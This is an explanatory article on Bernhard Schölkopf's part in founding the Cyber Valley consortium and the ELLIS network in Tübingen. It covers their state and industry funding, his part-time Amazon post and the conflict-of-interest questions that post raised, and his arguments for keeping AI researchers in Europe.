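# Bernhard Schölkopf and Cyber Valley: founding, industry ties and the public defence

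## How Schölkopf helped found Cyber Valley and ELLIS

Bernhard Schölkopf is a German machine-learning researcher in Tübingen, a university town south of Stuttgart. In 2016 he helped found Cyber Valley, a research consortium for AI and robotics that joins the state of Baden-Württemberg, the Max Planck Society, the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen and several large companies. Two years later he helped found ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of machine-learning researchers with sites across Europe. Both are based on the idea that Europe will lose its best AI researchers unless public institutes, company laboratories and start-ups are close to each other. From 2018 Cyber Valley drew protests in Tübingen, mainly over Amazon's involvement.

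Schölkopf, born in Stuttgart in 1968, studied physics and mathematics and received his doctorate in computer science in Berlin in 1997. He became known for his work on kernel methods, a family of algorithms that compare data points in pairs using a similarity function, the kernel. The kernel lets a technique that can only draw straight lines through data find curved patterns too. From about 2005 he turned to causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what, rather than just what tends to occur together. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists brief periods at a German national research centre, Microsoft Research in Cambridge and a biotech start-up in New York. In 2001 he became a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, and in 2011 a founding director at the new Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS), a post he still holds. He also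 worked part-time for Amazon from 2017 to 2023.

### A consortium that grew out of one institute

The Max Planck Society runs institutes for basic research outside the German universities, mostly with public money. A few directors lead each institute, and each runs a department and chooses its research topics. The institutes depend on universities to award doctorates, so they tend to set up joint graduate schools with nearby universities. MPI-IS has two sites. At the launch, the Tübingen site covered machine learning, computer vision and robotics, while the Stuttgart site worked on tiny robots and on materials that learn, according to the Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Kurzporträts der Partner* (2016).

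In *Verkübelt und verkabelt* (2023), the Tübingen cultural scholars Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik trace the idea of a big AI site in the region to discussions inside the Max Planck Society around 2008, and they see MPI-IS as its first result. Tübingen suited the plan because it already had a cluster of neuroscience and biology institutes, and the study of real brains directly inspired work on artificial ones. By their account, the plan for a larger consortium then developed inside MPI-IS. Several of Tübingen's later professors of machine learning began their careers there, and the first start-ups came out of it. The first contacts with Bosch, and later with Amazon, came through its graduates.

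Three people presented Cyber Valley at its launch on 15 December 2016 in the Neues Schloss, a palace in central Stuttgart: Winfried Kretschmann, the head of the state government; Theresia Bauer, the state's science minister; and Martin Stratmann, president of the Max Planck Society. The partners apparently signed a letter of intent, according to a photo caption in Innovators Magazine's *Cyber Valley a potential game-changer for AI* (2016).

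The Max Planck Society's *Go-ahead for Cyber Valley* (2016) announced nine research groups to begin with and five more later. The society's background paper *Cyber Valley* divides the first nine into five at MPI-IS, which the core partners would fund, and four at the universities, which foundations would fund. The partners also planned ten professorships. Each university would turn two of its own into "bridging" posts with MPI-IS, and the state would pay for two more at each. Bosch would endow a chair in machine learning in Tübingen, and Daimler a chair in entrepreneurship in Stuttgart. A joint doctoral school would open in summer 2017 and train 100 students over six years. For start-ups, the partners wanted to copy what Stanford University had done for Silicon Valley, and they promised to help researchers turn findings into companies. The state put up more than 50 million euros for the coming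 years, and a new building would follow in a second phase.

Schölkopf's own role is harder to establish. The launch releases name neither him nor Michael Black, a fellow director at MPI-IS who works on computer vision. The state's release, the Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Cyber Valley* (2016), credits the initiative to the Max Planck Society as a body. Cyber Valley's *2016* (2026) lists Schölkopf among the people who launched the consortium in the palace, along with Frank Allgöwer of the University of Stuttgart and Bernd Engler, the head of the University of Tübingen. The University of Stuttgart's *Mit Volldampf zur künstlichen Intelligenz* (2017) describes Allgöwer as a backer from the start.

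Schölkopf "played a key role" in founding both Cyber Valley and ELLIS, according to a January 2022 press release carried by the German science news service idw (2022). This is the clearest credit to him, but the release announced an institute he was about to lead, so it is hardly a neutral source, and it gives no details of his role. In it, he says "We created Cyber Valley and the ELLIS initiative". Bauer and the head of MPI-IS's coordination office have also said "we founded Cyber Valley".

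Most likely, Schölkopf, Black and their colleagues brought the scientific reputation and much of the plan, Stratmann put the Max Planck Society behind it, Bauer and Kretschmann found the money, and the universities provided professorships. Black later became the public face of Cyber Valley and appeared as its speaker at the fifth anniversary (idw, 2021). The two directors remember the aim a little differently. In Cyber Valley's 2026 retrospective, Black says the start-ups "were always the goal", while Schölkopf recalls believing that AI could change the world and wanting that change to be a good one.

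### Amazon, Facebook and the list of founders

Amazon was not part of Cyber Valley at its launch in December 2016. Both launch releases name six companies, including Facebook but not Amazon. Ten months later, the Max Planck Society's *Amazon wants to join Cyber Valley* announced that the company intended to take part. Amazon nevertheless appears today as a founding partner. Cyber Valley's *Academic & state partners* counts seven founding companies, and the 2026 retrospective wrongly places Amazon in the consortium "at its founding".

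| Company | Launch, December 2016 | Max Planck Society's list, October 2017 | Cyber Valley's "founding partners", 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, Bosch, Daimler (now Mercedes-Benz), Porsche, ZF Friedrichshafen | yes | yes | yes |
| Facebook | yes | no | no |
| IAV, a car-engineering firm | no | yes | yes |
| Amazon | no | intends to join | yes |

The label has some basis, though. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Beziehungen zwischen dem Cyber Valley und dem Landkreis Böblingen* (2025), a ministry's answer to a question in the state parliament, gives a "partner since" date for each of the seven companies. All the dates fall in the second half of 2018. Daimler's is the earliest, 5 July, and Amazon's is 1 December, a few days before those of Bosch and ZF. Bosch was already involved in 2016, so these are most likely the dates of the binding agreements that replaced the letter of intent. On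 that reading, Amazon joined after Cyber Valley was launched but before the consortium was finished, and was a founding partner under the contract.

Facebook's exit is harder to trace, and its reasons for leaving are unclear. The company was missing from the partner portraits that the state handed out on launch day and from Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Statements der Partner* (2016), so its commitment may have been weak from the start. Reuters' *Amazon backs German artificial intelligence research hub* (2017) still named it as a backer on 23 October 2017, the day of Amazon's announcement, but the Max Planck Society's release no longer did. Facebook is also absent from the ministry's 2025 list.

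### What the state has paid

The 50 million euros of 2016 were a small first instalment. In November 2022 the science ministry told Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik that the state had put about 165 million euros into Cyber Valley since 2016 and had set aside another 180 million for buildings. The official figures are not fully consistent, since the anniversary release of December 2021 had already given the amount invested as around 180 million. The total was over 370 million by June 2024, according to Cyber Valley (2024), and about 433 million by the end of 2024, according to the ministry's 2025 answer.

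That last figure is the most useful, because the ministry itemised it. It covers funding that the state had approved and begun to pay, but not all of it had been spent, since some programmes run into the 2030s. It includes about 300 million for construction and the purchase of a building, 30 million for the Tübingen AI Center (a joint centre of the university and MPI-IS), 19 million for the Cyber Valley professorships, 10.6 million for extra research groups at MPI-IS and 5.3 million for the doctoral school.

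The companies paid far less than the state. According to the 2021 release, the industry partners' support for research groups comes to 7.5 million euros for 2018 to 2022, plus the two endowed chairs. The 7.5 million is about four per cent of the 180 million listed for the state. This comparison leaves out what firms such as Amazon and Bosch spend on their own laboratories near the campus, but taxpayers still fund most of the partnership.

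### From an open letter to an institute

On 24 April 2018 a group of researchers published an open letter calling for a European machine-learning laboratory, ELLIS. They warned that Europe was "not keeping up" with North America and China (ELLIS, 2018). They wanted governments to fund the laboratory jointly, on the model of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, with sites wherever the strongest researchers already worked. Each site might need around 100 million euros for infrastructure and a yearly budget rising to 30 million euros within ten years. They also proposed a European doctoral programme and wanted researchers to be able to divide their time between ELLIS and a university or company laboratory. They asked for all this to start in 2018.

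TechHQ's *Scientists call for establishment of European AI lab* gives the number of signatories as 20, while Science|Business gives it as almost 200. The first figure is probably the original group, and the second probably includes people who added their names later, since ELLIS kept an open list of endorsers. A press release from the University of Tübingen (2018) lists the institutions involved: MPI-IS, the French computer science institute INRIA, the universities of Amsterdam, Cambridge and Tübingen, ETH Zürich, the Hebrew University in Jerusalem and the École normale supérieure in Paris. The press contact was Matthias Bethge, a Tübingen professor, not Schölkopf.

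An earlier version of the letter, titled *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*, proposed France and Germany as the core and praised Tübingen for its "top Max Planck departments". It also listed Amazon's Tübingen laboratory among the American ones that made European sites more attractive. The present text drops these names, welcomes more countries, and changes the claim that "most" of the top laboratories are in North America to "many".

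Two months after the letter, researchers from across AI put forward a rival proposal, CLAIRE (now CAIRNE). Many of them did not work on machine learning, and they asked for investment in every branch of the field. The two groups agreed to endorse each other. The ELLIS side kept its narrower focus because it believed that learning systems were driving the progress and offered the best route to human-level AI, a judgment that looks sound at the end of 2026.

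ELLIS became a legal body on 6 December 2018 in Montreal, during NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. ELLIS (2018) lists Schölkopf among seven leading founders, along with Zoubin Ghahramani, Sepp Hochreiter, Cordelia Schmid and Max Welling. Bosch, Porsche, Siemens, Amazon, Facebook and Google promised support. ELLIS had no public money yet, and Science|Business reported that it would start small, with companies sponsoring a few doctoral posts and fellowships.

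Schölkopf was president until 2024. Under him ELLIS grew mainly by recognising groups at existing institutions as "units". It had 30 units by September 2020 and 39 by mid-2023. ELLIS (2020) lists Bethge and Schölkopf as joint heads of the Tübingen unit. The number grew quickly partly because a unit is cheap to set up, as its host already employs the researchers. The laboratory that the letter had asked for, with its own staff and budget, took longer.

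In January 2022 Hans-Werner Hector, a co-founder of the software company SAP, signed an agreement to fund an ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, together with Kretschmann, Bauer, Schölkopf and Engler, in the same Stuttgart palace. His Hector Foundation promised 100 million euros over ten years, and the state added 25 million. Schölkopf thanked Hector for the chance to talk at length about where AI was heading. The foundation had already given Schölkopf its science prize in 2018.

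The institute formally began work on 1 July 2023 with Schölkopf as scientific director (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *Top European location for artificial intelligence*). Four group leaders joined that autumn, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (2023) reported plans for up to 15. The institute officially opened on 21 June 2024, when Petra Olschowski, Bauer's successor as science minister, presented it as the first of its kind.

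The first ELLIS Institute only partly achieves what the letter proposed. The donation and the state's 25 million come to about 12.5 million euros a year, well short of the 30 million the signatories had in mind for a mature site, although the state is also paying for the building. One German state and one rich family built the institute, without the backing of a group of governments.

### Both organisations in 2026

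Cyber Valley has kept its original core and added new partners. Fraunhofer, Germany's large applied research organisation, joined in 2019. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which had shown interest in 2016, followed in 2024. A limited company, Cyber Valley GmbH, now runs the networks and public relations. In April 2025 the ministry counted 94 start-ups in Cyber Valley's network and more than 32 other business partners, most of which had joined since the start of 2024.

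ELLIS is still adding units. Eight universities and research institutions in North Rhine-Westphalia set one up in May 2026 and held their scientific kick-off in October. Winter (2026) reports in *ELLIS Unit NRW Launches Scientific Collaboration at Kick-off Event* that the unit has more than 40 lead researchers and over 300 doctoral and postdoctoral scientists. That makes it much larger than the institute in Tübingen was planned to be.

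In May 2026 the Tübingen institute launched KE:SAI with Kyutai, a Paris laboratory whose backers include the French businessman Xavier Niel and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Cyber Valley's *Prof. Bernhard Schölkopf* describes KE:SAI as a Franco-German partnership for open science in "physical AI", meaning AI for robots and other machines that act in the world. Schölkopf had been on Kyutai's scientific committee since the laboratory launched in November 2023.

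## The case for keeping AI researchers in Europe through industry partnership

Schölkopf summarized his argument in *Don’t chase after the Americans*, a late 2023 interview with the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. He said that the best graduates used to aim for a career in science, but many now want to join a top industrial laboratory. A region that hopes to attract them therefore needs "a mix of academic research, industrial labs, and startups". He said Cyber Valley was meant to provide that mix.

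Graduates may want to work in industry, but inviting American companies to Tübingen needs a further justification. Schölkopf had given one in December 2018, when ELLIS was just starting. He told Science|Business that companies would headhunt researchers through ELLIS, "but they would do that anyway". Students find industry internships very attractive, so he wanted the ones in Europe to be better than those in America. "We can't hide good students from them," he said, and he thought Europe would lose if it tried. Likewise, he would have preferred DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought, to stay independent, but was glad that it was still in Europe.

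Schölkopf's case is partly that if companies are going to hire the researchers, they should at least do it nearby. When Amazon announced its plans for Tübingen in October 2017, he also told the Max Planck Society that money from the partners would improve the training of young researchers, for science as well as industry. The 2018 ELLIS open letter added that company laboratories make a place more attractive to students, and that some of the people who train there go on to found start-ups. According to the Max Planck Society, Stratmann, its president at the time, said a joint research hub with Amazon would let researchers try out AI in the real world on a large scale, an opportunity he called particularly rare in Germany.

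Europe's universities lose some researchers to America and others to companies. A company laboratory next to the campus may reduce the first loss but worsen the second, because a professor who joins it stays in Europe but may stop teaching. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, a Milan computer scientist involved in ELLIS, warned in the same Science|Business article that soon nobody might be left in academia to teach AI. The signatories' answer was the split post, like the one Schölkopf had with Amazon. That keeps some teaching at the university, but only for as long as the researcher wants both jobs.

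The Leopoldina's headline is a little stronger than what Schölkopf said, because it leaves out the word "just". The interviewer had asked whether Europe stood any chance when training a large language model cost billions and only a few American companies could afford it. Schölkopf saw three options: train a model from scratch, adapt an existing one, or use a model from OpenAI or Google through its interface. Universities and Max Planck institutes lacked the computing power for the first. He then said that Europe "should not just chase after" the Americans and should make sure that innovation happened in Europe as well. He was not telling Europe to give up on large models or to avoid American companies. By March 2025 the Tübingen AI Center had joined a consortium to build an open-source language model at least comparable to that of DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

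That month Cem Özdemir, then Germany's research minister, visited the centre, and Schölkopf asked him for much more than Cyber Valley. According to the Tübingen AI Center, he said Europe needed "at least ten to fifteen world-class AI research institutes" in the same scientific league as ETH Zürich and Max Planck, which should also support spin-offs. At the prices in the 2018 letter, that many institutes would cost 1 to 1.5 billion euros to build and eventually 300 to 450 million a year to run. At the end of 2025 ELLIS had two, in Tübingen and Finland. In the quoted request Schölkopf puts public institutes first and does not mention company laboratories, but a single sentence in a press release hardly proves that he had changed his mind.

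### The appeal to European values

Schölkopf also argued that Europe had to attract and keep the world's top minds if it wanted AI "in line with the values of Europe's open societies", according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *European Commission Vice-President Vestager visits Cyber Valley* (2020). He was speaking on 20 February 2020, when Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president, visited Tübingen a day after the Commission published its white paper on AI. Kretschmann made a similar appeal at the same meeting. In 2023 Schölkopf described the new ELLIS Institute's research as "anchored in European values", according to Tübingen AI Center's *Europe's first ELLIS Institute is launched in Tübingen*.

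The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A continent that buys all its AI from abroad has less say in how the technology works, and the signatories of the open letter wanted Europe to help shape how AI changes the world. But neither of Schölkopf's statements explains how a researcher's values get into a product. This omission matters most when the researcher works for a foreign company. Managers in Seattle can still decide what Amazon sells, even if an engineer in Tübingen cares a great deal about privacy.

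In 2018 Schölkopf told Science|Business that Europeans should work with the American companies and push them towards open research and open-source software. The open letter turned this into a rule that joint research by industry and publicly funded scientists would have to be openly publishable. Under the letter, ELLIS would also take only a modest share in its researchers' start-ups and make no further claims if they set up in a partner country. Such rules can at least affect what a company does with shared research. Critics in Tübingen thought the talk of European values served mainly to justify the research.

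### Two supervisors in two countries

ELLIS applies the same idea across borders. Schölkopf told the Leopoldina that Europe had other excellent places for research, such as Cambridge and ETH Zürich, and that ELLIS wanted to connect them. He gave the example of a doctoral student having supervisors in two countries, "a bonus which you would not get in the same way in America". A student who belongs to two good sites gets some of the range of a large American university, which no single European site can match.

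The ELLIS doctoral programme began in 2020. Students can apply through a yearly central call, or an ELLIS member can nominate someone who already has a first-author paper at a leading venue. They then choose one of three tracks, which ELLIS sets out in its annual report for 2025:

| Track | Partners | Time requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | two academic institutions in different European countries | at least six months with the second supervisor |
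| Industry | one academic institution and one European company, which may be in the same city | at least six months with the second supervisor, and at least half the time in academia |
| Interdisciplinary | two academic institutions, with one supervisor from outside machine learning | at least half the time with the main supervisor and six months with the second |

The exchange is shorter than the founders planned in 2018, when they wanted students to spend at least a year at a second site. The industry track also relaxes the cross-border rule, so a student can complete it without leaving town, which makes it more like Cyber Valley than like the rest of ELLIS.

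The programme admitted 121 of the 2,111 people who submitted full applications in the 2025/2026 round, about one in seventeen, according to ELLIS (2026). Of those admitted, 69 per cent already lived in Europe, so fewer than 40 came from outside it. The programme now has about 500 students, with 83 per cent on the academic track and only 13 per cent, or roughly 65 people, on the industry track. Companies also sponsor positions and events, but the main attraction seems to be having two good academic supervisors.

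### The stability of an academic post

In October 2019, Times Higher Education asked Schölkopf whether offers from technology companies tempted him (*Interview with Bernhard Schölkopf*, 2019). He said that companies regularly approached him, as they did many academics, and that there were always some very attractive industrial laboratories, but that none had "historically reached the stability of an academic environment". He thought many of the most surprising developments came from academia, perhaps because tenure (a permanent post that is very hard to lose) gives people complete freedom and independence.

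This fits his case for partnership in that a region would be unwise to depend on companies alone, since a company can close a laboratory or change direction when business is bad. If the public institutes are stable, the region keeps a core of researchers when a company leaves.

The case is weaker for the graduates in Schölkopf's Leopoldina argument, because they do not have tenure. A Max Planck director can have both academic freedom and a company salary, but someone who has just finished a doctorate usually has to choose between a temporary university contract and a well-paid job. If stability and freedom are what academia does best, the obvious way to keep young researchers is to offer more of them permanent posts, which does not require a company. The ELLIS founders also proposed permanent jobs for outstanding people early in their careers, with a path up to full professor, and called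 this "a major step towards avoiding brain drain to the US". They wrote that AI research had no shortage of funding, but that Europe had too few kinds of academic post that could attract top people.

His point about surprising developments has also held up poorly. The open letter had already conceded that industry offered "substantial research freedom, and higher salaries", and by 2023 Schölkopf himself was saying that universities lacked the computing power to train large models. Without that computing power, even researchers with tenure cannot do such work. According to his October 2025 CV, a former student of his at OpenAI did core work on the o1, o3 and GPT-5 reasoning models, which set a new state of the art.

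### Start-ups, research groups and applications

Supporters of Cyber Valley mostly point to its growth. At the opening of the ELLIS Institute in June 2024, Patrick Cramer, Stratmann's successor as president of the Max Planck Society, cited 67 start-ups that had settled in Cyber Valley in seven years, nine new research groups and more than 2,000 applications to its doctoral school (Cramer, 2024, *Ein Hotspot für KI in Deutschland und Europa*).

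The start-up figure seems to count the members of Cyber Valley's start-up network. Olschowski said in June 2024 that three to five start-ups were joining every month, including existing young companies as well as new ones founded by AI researchers (idw). The nine research groups match the number the partners announced in 2016, so they kept that promise. Cyber Valley had already reported the 2,000 applications in its review of the first five years.

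The doctoral school has a better record than the speech suggests. Leila Masri, who coordinates it, says in Cyber Valley's *2017* (2026) that the school met its six-year target in less than two years and had recruited more than 400 students by the end of the six years. It now has over 300 doctoral researchers and more than 150 graduates. A recent admissions round drew a record 797 completed applications, according to Cyber Valley's *International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems*.

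Still, most of this might have happened without the companies. AI was booming everywhere, and applications also rose at programmes with little industry involvement. Registrations for the ELLIS doctoral programme grew by roughly 60 per cent in a single year, to more than 3,160 (ELLIS, 2024), and reached about 4,500 in the 2025/2026 round. Tübingen also had a strong Max Planck institute before Cyber Valley existed, and most of the money that followed came from the state. Public money on that scale would have drawn good people to most university towns. The supporters' figures don't compare Tübingen with a similar site that had the public money but no company partners, which would be needed to separate the effect of the partnership.

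### Where the researchers go

The more direct test is whether the researchers stay. The evidence supports Schölkopf's broad premise that Europe is losing AI talent. Kiorri's (2026) Euronews article *The AI brain drain* cites a 2024 report by the research organisation Interface, which found that European countries were losing significant AI talent to the United States. Germany has a persistent outflow of senior people to the US, the UK and Switzerland. Europe as a whole still gains technology workers, but the net gain fell from about 52,000 in 2022 to 26,000 in 2024, according to the investment firm Atomico. These figures cover AI professionals or technology workers in general, and do not isolate people leaving universities or researchers at Cyber Valley.

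Whether industry partnership can keep researchers in Europe depends on why they leave. AI salaries in the US are typically 30 to 70 per cent higher than in most of Europe, and the US has most of the largest computing clusters. Kiorri also notes that few European institutions combine excellent research, large-scale computing and commercialisation in one place, which is close to Schölkopf's diagnosis. A company laboratory in Tübingen helps if it brings American pay and computing power, but a graduate offered only a famous name and an internship still has good reason to move to California.

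Schölkopf's CV names ten prominent former students and postdocs. Giambattista Parascandolo leads OpenAI's reasoning team, Joaquin Candela is listed as its "head of preparedness", and Olivier Bousquet is a director at Google, working in Zürich. Schölkopf also counts more than 50 people in tenured or tenure-track posts. Six of the ten work in Europe, with three in Zürich, two in Britain and only Karsten Borgwardt, a Max Planck director in Germany, inside the European Union. Schölkopf has always counted Britain and Switzerland as part of the Europe he wants to strengthen, but a German taxpayer might disagree.

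Most of the ten trained with him long before 2016, so their careers cannot show whether Cyber Valley works. Parascandolo is the exception, and his career is awkward for the case because he is a recent student and a graduate of the ELLIS doctoral programme, the kind of person the two organisations hoped to keep. In August 2026 he returned to Tübingen for the programme's first alumni meeting, which Schölkopf had initiated. ELLIS's report of the meeting named two other alumni, Luigi Gresele, at the University of Copenhagen, and Zhijing Jin, at the University of Toronto, who also keeps a post at MPI-IS.

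Three people are too few to judge by, and fuller figures are hard to find. ELLIS describes its doctoral programme as a key instrument for "retaining AI talent in Europe" and reports applications, nationalities and research interests in detail. The programme had 58 graduates by the end of 2025, but its chapter in the annual report does not give their destinations. The *Alumni* page of IMPRS-IS, the Cyber Valley doctoral school, lists only graduates who chose to appear there. Masri says alumni now host student visits at companies such as Bosch, so at least some have gone to a Cyber Valley partner. The two programmes have little more than 200 graduates between them, and a short survey of where they work now would test Schölkopf's argument better than another count of applications.

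## Schölkopf's posts at Amazon and other industry ties

Schölkopf had worked in company research long before Amazon came to Tübingen. His main doctoral adviser, Vladimir Vapnik, worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, according to Schölkopf's page at MPI-IS. A Max Planck Society biography says Schölkopf also did industrial research there, though his CV does not list it as a job. He spent 1999 to 2000 at Microsoft Research in Cambridge and led a group at Biowulf Technologies, a New York biotech start-up, until 2001. His CV lists no company post for the next sixteen years.

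### From scholar to vice president

On 23 October 2017, Amazon and the Max Planck Society announced that Schölkopf and Michael Black would become "distinguished Amazon scholars". An Amazon Scholar is a professor who works for the company part-time. The Max Planck Society said the two directors would support Amazon's new research centre in Tübingen. Amazon (2017) went a little further, saying they would "support the leadership of the new center" while continuing their work at the institute.

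In November 2019 Schölkopf was "scientific advisor" to a new Amazon laboratory in Tübingen. In April 2022 Amazon Science's *Amazon helps create first conference on causal learning and reasoning* called him "an Amazon vice president and distinguished scientist", but his CV now uses that title for the whole period from 2017 to 2023. His page at MPI-IS, which includes honours from 2022, still lists him as a "Distinguished Amazon Scholar". That title may just not have been updated, since the page's publication list dates from February 2019.

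The difference matters because "vice president" suggests an executive role, whereas "scholar" suggests a visiting one. The later title was most likely a senior rank for scientists. Yasser Jadidi, who had come from Bosch's AI centre, ran the Tübingen laboratory day to day.

The terms of the job are less clear. Schölkopf's CV lists it only as "part-time", and the 2017 announcements don't include hours or pay. In October 2019 he told Times Higher Education that he spent a little more than half his time on research and the rest on administration, reference letters and committees, but he did not say how much of his time went to Amazon. The announcements also don't mention formal approval by the Max Planck Society, but the society announced the post itself and its president welcomed the partnership.

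### Causality and search results

Amazon wanted Schölkopf for his work on causal inference. The company said in its 2017 release that this research helps AI systems predict how customers will react to automated decisions, such as the order of search results.

Suppose Amazon's records show that customers mostly buy the first product on the page. They may buy it because it suits them best, or because they see it first. If Amazon moves another product to the top, sales will shift to that product much more if customers were buying whatever they saw first. A system that only learns which things occur together cannot distinguish the two cases, because the old records look the same in both.

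In Amazon Science's *Bernhard Schölkopf wins German AI Innovation Award*, Schölkopf used cows as an example to explain the general problem. If every cow in the training pictures stands on a green pasture, a program can use the green to recognise cows, and it will do well until it has to recognise a cow on a beach. Causal methods try to predict what happens when conditions change or somebody intervenes. The article describes his work at Amazon as applying such methods to "customer-oriented problems".

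Jadidi described another use in an interview with Amazon, saying that causal analysis can find the best way to prevent late deliveries in a supply chain with many parts, suppliers and warehouses. Amazon teams from the supply chain to the cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), have used the company's causal algorithms, according to Amazon Science's *AWS contributes novel causal machine learning algorithms to DoWhy Python library*. Amazon later added these algorithms to DoWhy, an open-source library that Microsoft had started. One of the scientists involved was Dominik Janzing, who had written a book on causal inference with Schölkopf. It is hard to tell how much of this work Schölkopf did himself.

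### What Amazon brought to Tübingen

Amazon's commitments came in three rounds:

| Announced | Commitment | Size | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Contribution to Cyber Valley | 1.25 million euros over several years | research groups in Stuttgart and Tübingen |
| October 2017 | Amazon Research Awards | 420,000 euros a year | doctoral and postdoctoral researchers at MPI-IS |
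| October 2017 | Research centre next to MPI-IS | 100 jobs planned within five years | Amazon's own research |
| November 2019 | "Lablet" for open research, inside the centre | no separate budget announced | Amazon researchers and academic partners |
| 2022 | Science Hub | nearly 700,000 euros in the first year of a planned five | four Max Planck institutes |

At 420,000 euros a year, the research awards would come to 2.1 million euros over five years, more than Amazon promised to Cyber Valley's research groups. The awards were all for Schölkopf's and Black's own institute. Each year's money would pay for about seven young researchers, at roughly 60,000 euros per person.

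Black was also tied to Amazon through Body Labs, a New York firm he had co-founded, which Amazon bought in 2017. Its software captures the shape and movement of the human body in three dimensions, which is clearly useful to a company that sells clothes online. Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2018), an anti-militarist association in Tübingen, put the purchase price at 50 to 100 million dollars, citing a press report from less than three weeks before the October announcement. The association also called Schölkopf one of the people responsible for Amazon's research centre, which fits the company's own wording about leadership.

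The centre was to concentrate on teaching computers to understand images, for products such as the voice assistant Alexa and the cloud business. For the Lablet, by contrast, Amazon (2019) promised that scientists could choose their own topics and would aim to publish their results, code and data. Schölkopf called this a "paradigm shift" and said the research was "curiosity-driven instead of aiming at incrementally improving products and applications". Amazon's later description of his own work as customer-oriented is in tension with that. The two descriptions can both be true, since a general method for finding causes is useful to a retailer as well as to an astronomer, but the Lablet also had a commercial purpose. Jadidi said that exposure to real data and business problems was the reason for having it.

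The Science Hub was Amazon's first outside the United States. It paid for six doctoral fellowships, three of them with departments at MPI-IS, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon and Max Planck Society launch Science Hub*. The agreement also allowed Max Planck scientists to work part-time at Amazon, an arrangement like the one Schölkopf already had.

### The companies' share of the money

The Max Planck Society said in 2017 that Amazon would contribute 1.25 million euros "like the other Cyber Valley partners from industry". The seven industry partners would therefore contribute 8.75 million in total. The state had invested around 180 million in Cyber Valley by December 2021, so the companies' planned contribution was about 5 per cent of the state's, and Amazon's was less than 1 per cent.

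The companies seem to have paid a little less than this. The 7.5 million that Cyber Valley (2021) reported for 2018 to 2022 is exactly six times 1.25 million. Cyber Valley (2025) lists six founding partners as contributors to its 5-million-euro research fund, leaving out only Daimler. Perhaps Daimler made no regular contribution because its foundation was endowing a chair, although Bosch endowed a chair and also paid into the fund.

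Both percentages are poor measures of the companies' influence because they leave out the research awards, the Science Hub, the two endowed chairs and everything the firms spend on their own laboratories. If Amazon did hire 100 people and each cost it 100,000 euros a year, which is probably a low guess, its payroll in Tübingen would be 10 million euros a year, more than all seven partners together had promised the research groups. The percentages also compare different periods, since the state's total starts in 2016 and the companies' payments start in 2018.

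The comparison also mixes different kinds of spending, since most of the state's money goes into buildings, while the companies' contributions go to research. The list that the science ministry gave the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg includes about 12 million euros for additional research groups at MPI-IS and the two universities, in programmes that run as late as 2030. The companies' 7.5 million euros is nearly 40 per cent of the two amounts combined. This figure is rough because it leaves out what the Max Planck Society and the universities contribute, but it suggests that the companies matter much more to the research groups than to Cyber Valley as a whole.

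### One person on both sides

Schölkopf had a conflict of interest because he helped found and shape Cyber Valley, directed an institute that received Amazon's money, and worked for Amazon. His duty to one employer could conflict with his duty to another, whether or not he ever acted on it.

Schölkopf's two jobs were closely connected in two of the six 2022 fellowships, which paired Amazon's causality team in Tübingen with the Empirical Inference department at MPI-IS. He headed that department and worked part-time on causality at Amazon's Tübingen laboratory. That year, Amazon was also one of three top-tier sponsors of a new academic conference on causal learning, which Schölkopf helped organise.

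Even so, there is a good case for double posts, because a leading researcher with a company job on the side still runs a public department and trains doctoral students. A full-time move to industry would end that work. As supporters of double posts hoped, Schölkopf remained a Max Planck director throughout and took on another public institute in the year his Amazon post ended. Thomas Brox, a computer vision professor in Freiburg, joined the Tübingen laboratory as a Scholar in January 2020 under the same kind of arrangement.

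Students can also benefit, because Amazon has data and computing power on a scale that universities rarely match. The company employs doctoral students in Tübingen, and its scientists help supervise them. Jadidi said this reduced the academic partners' workload, and that Amazon encouraged its researchers to lecture at universities. That partly addresses the fear that companies will leave nobody to teach AI, but it also makes public teaching more dependent on a company's goodwill. Black said the Science Hub would preserve "the high academic standards and independence of Max Planck". He was not a neutral judge, since he had sold a company to Amazon and worked for it as a Scholar until December 2021.

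Critics of double posts worry first about research topics. A company can influence research without giving orders, by funding only the questions it finds useful. There is little evidence of this in Schölkopf's case. He had turned to causal inference about twelve years before he joined Amazon, so the company seems to have hired him for an interest he already had. The fellowship topics in his department were also fairly general. One was about combining data sets that cover different variables, which could help a hospital as much as a retailer. Amazon may have had more effect on the students and younger scientists around him, who had not yet chosen a field and could see which fields had money.

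Divided loyalty is the more serious problem. If a doctoral student in the department found a better way to rank search results, the institute would want to publish it, while Amazon might prefer to use it first. Bosch and the car makers, which also funded Cyber Valley, might wonder whether a co-founder employed by Amazon would treat them equally. Schölkopf's argument for company laboratories in Tübingen also favoured his second employer. He almost certainly believed it, and many of the researchers behind ELLIS made the same case, but the public could not easily tell whether he was speaking as a Max Planck director or as an Amazon scientist. The 2019 press release described him as both in one sentence.

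There were some safeguards. The 2022 agreement between Amazon and the Max Planck Society set rules for intellectual property and allowed joint publications, and the Lablet had promised openness from the start. Schölkopf's institute page also states that his department "and/or members of the department (incl. myself)" receive funding from Amazon, Google, Bosch, Facebook and public bodies and foundations. That is more than many academics disclose, but it gives no amounts and does not separate his own income from the department's grants. The society's announcement of the Science Hub also did not explain who would decide on projects with Amazon when a director also worked there. Publishing his hours and keeping him out of such decisions would have been easy and would have answered much of the criticism.

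### Kyutai and the years since Amazon

Schölkopf's CV lists his Amazon post as ending in 2023 but doesn't give a month. When he joined Kyutai's scientific committee that November, he was on Cyber Valley's board and president of ELLIS, according to Cyber Valley's *Launch of Europe’s independent AI research lab* (2023). The committee had three members, including the language researcher Yejin Choi (Kyutai, 2023).

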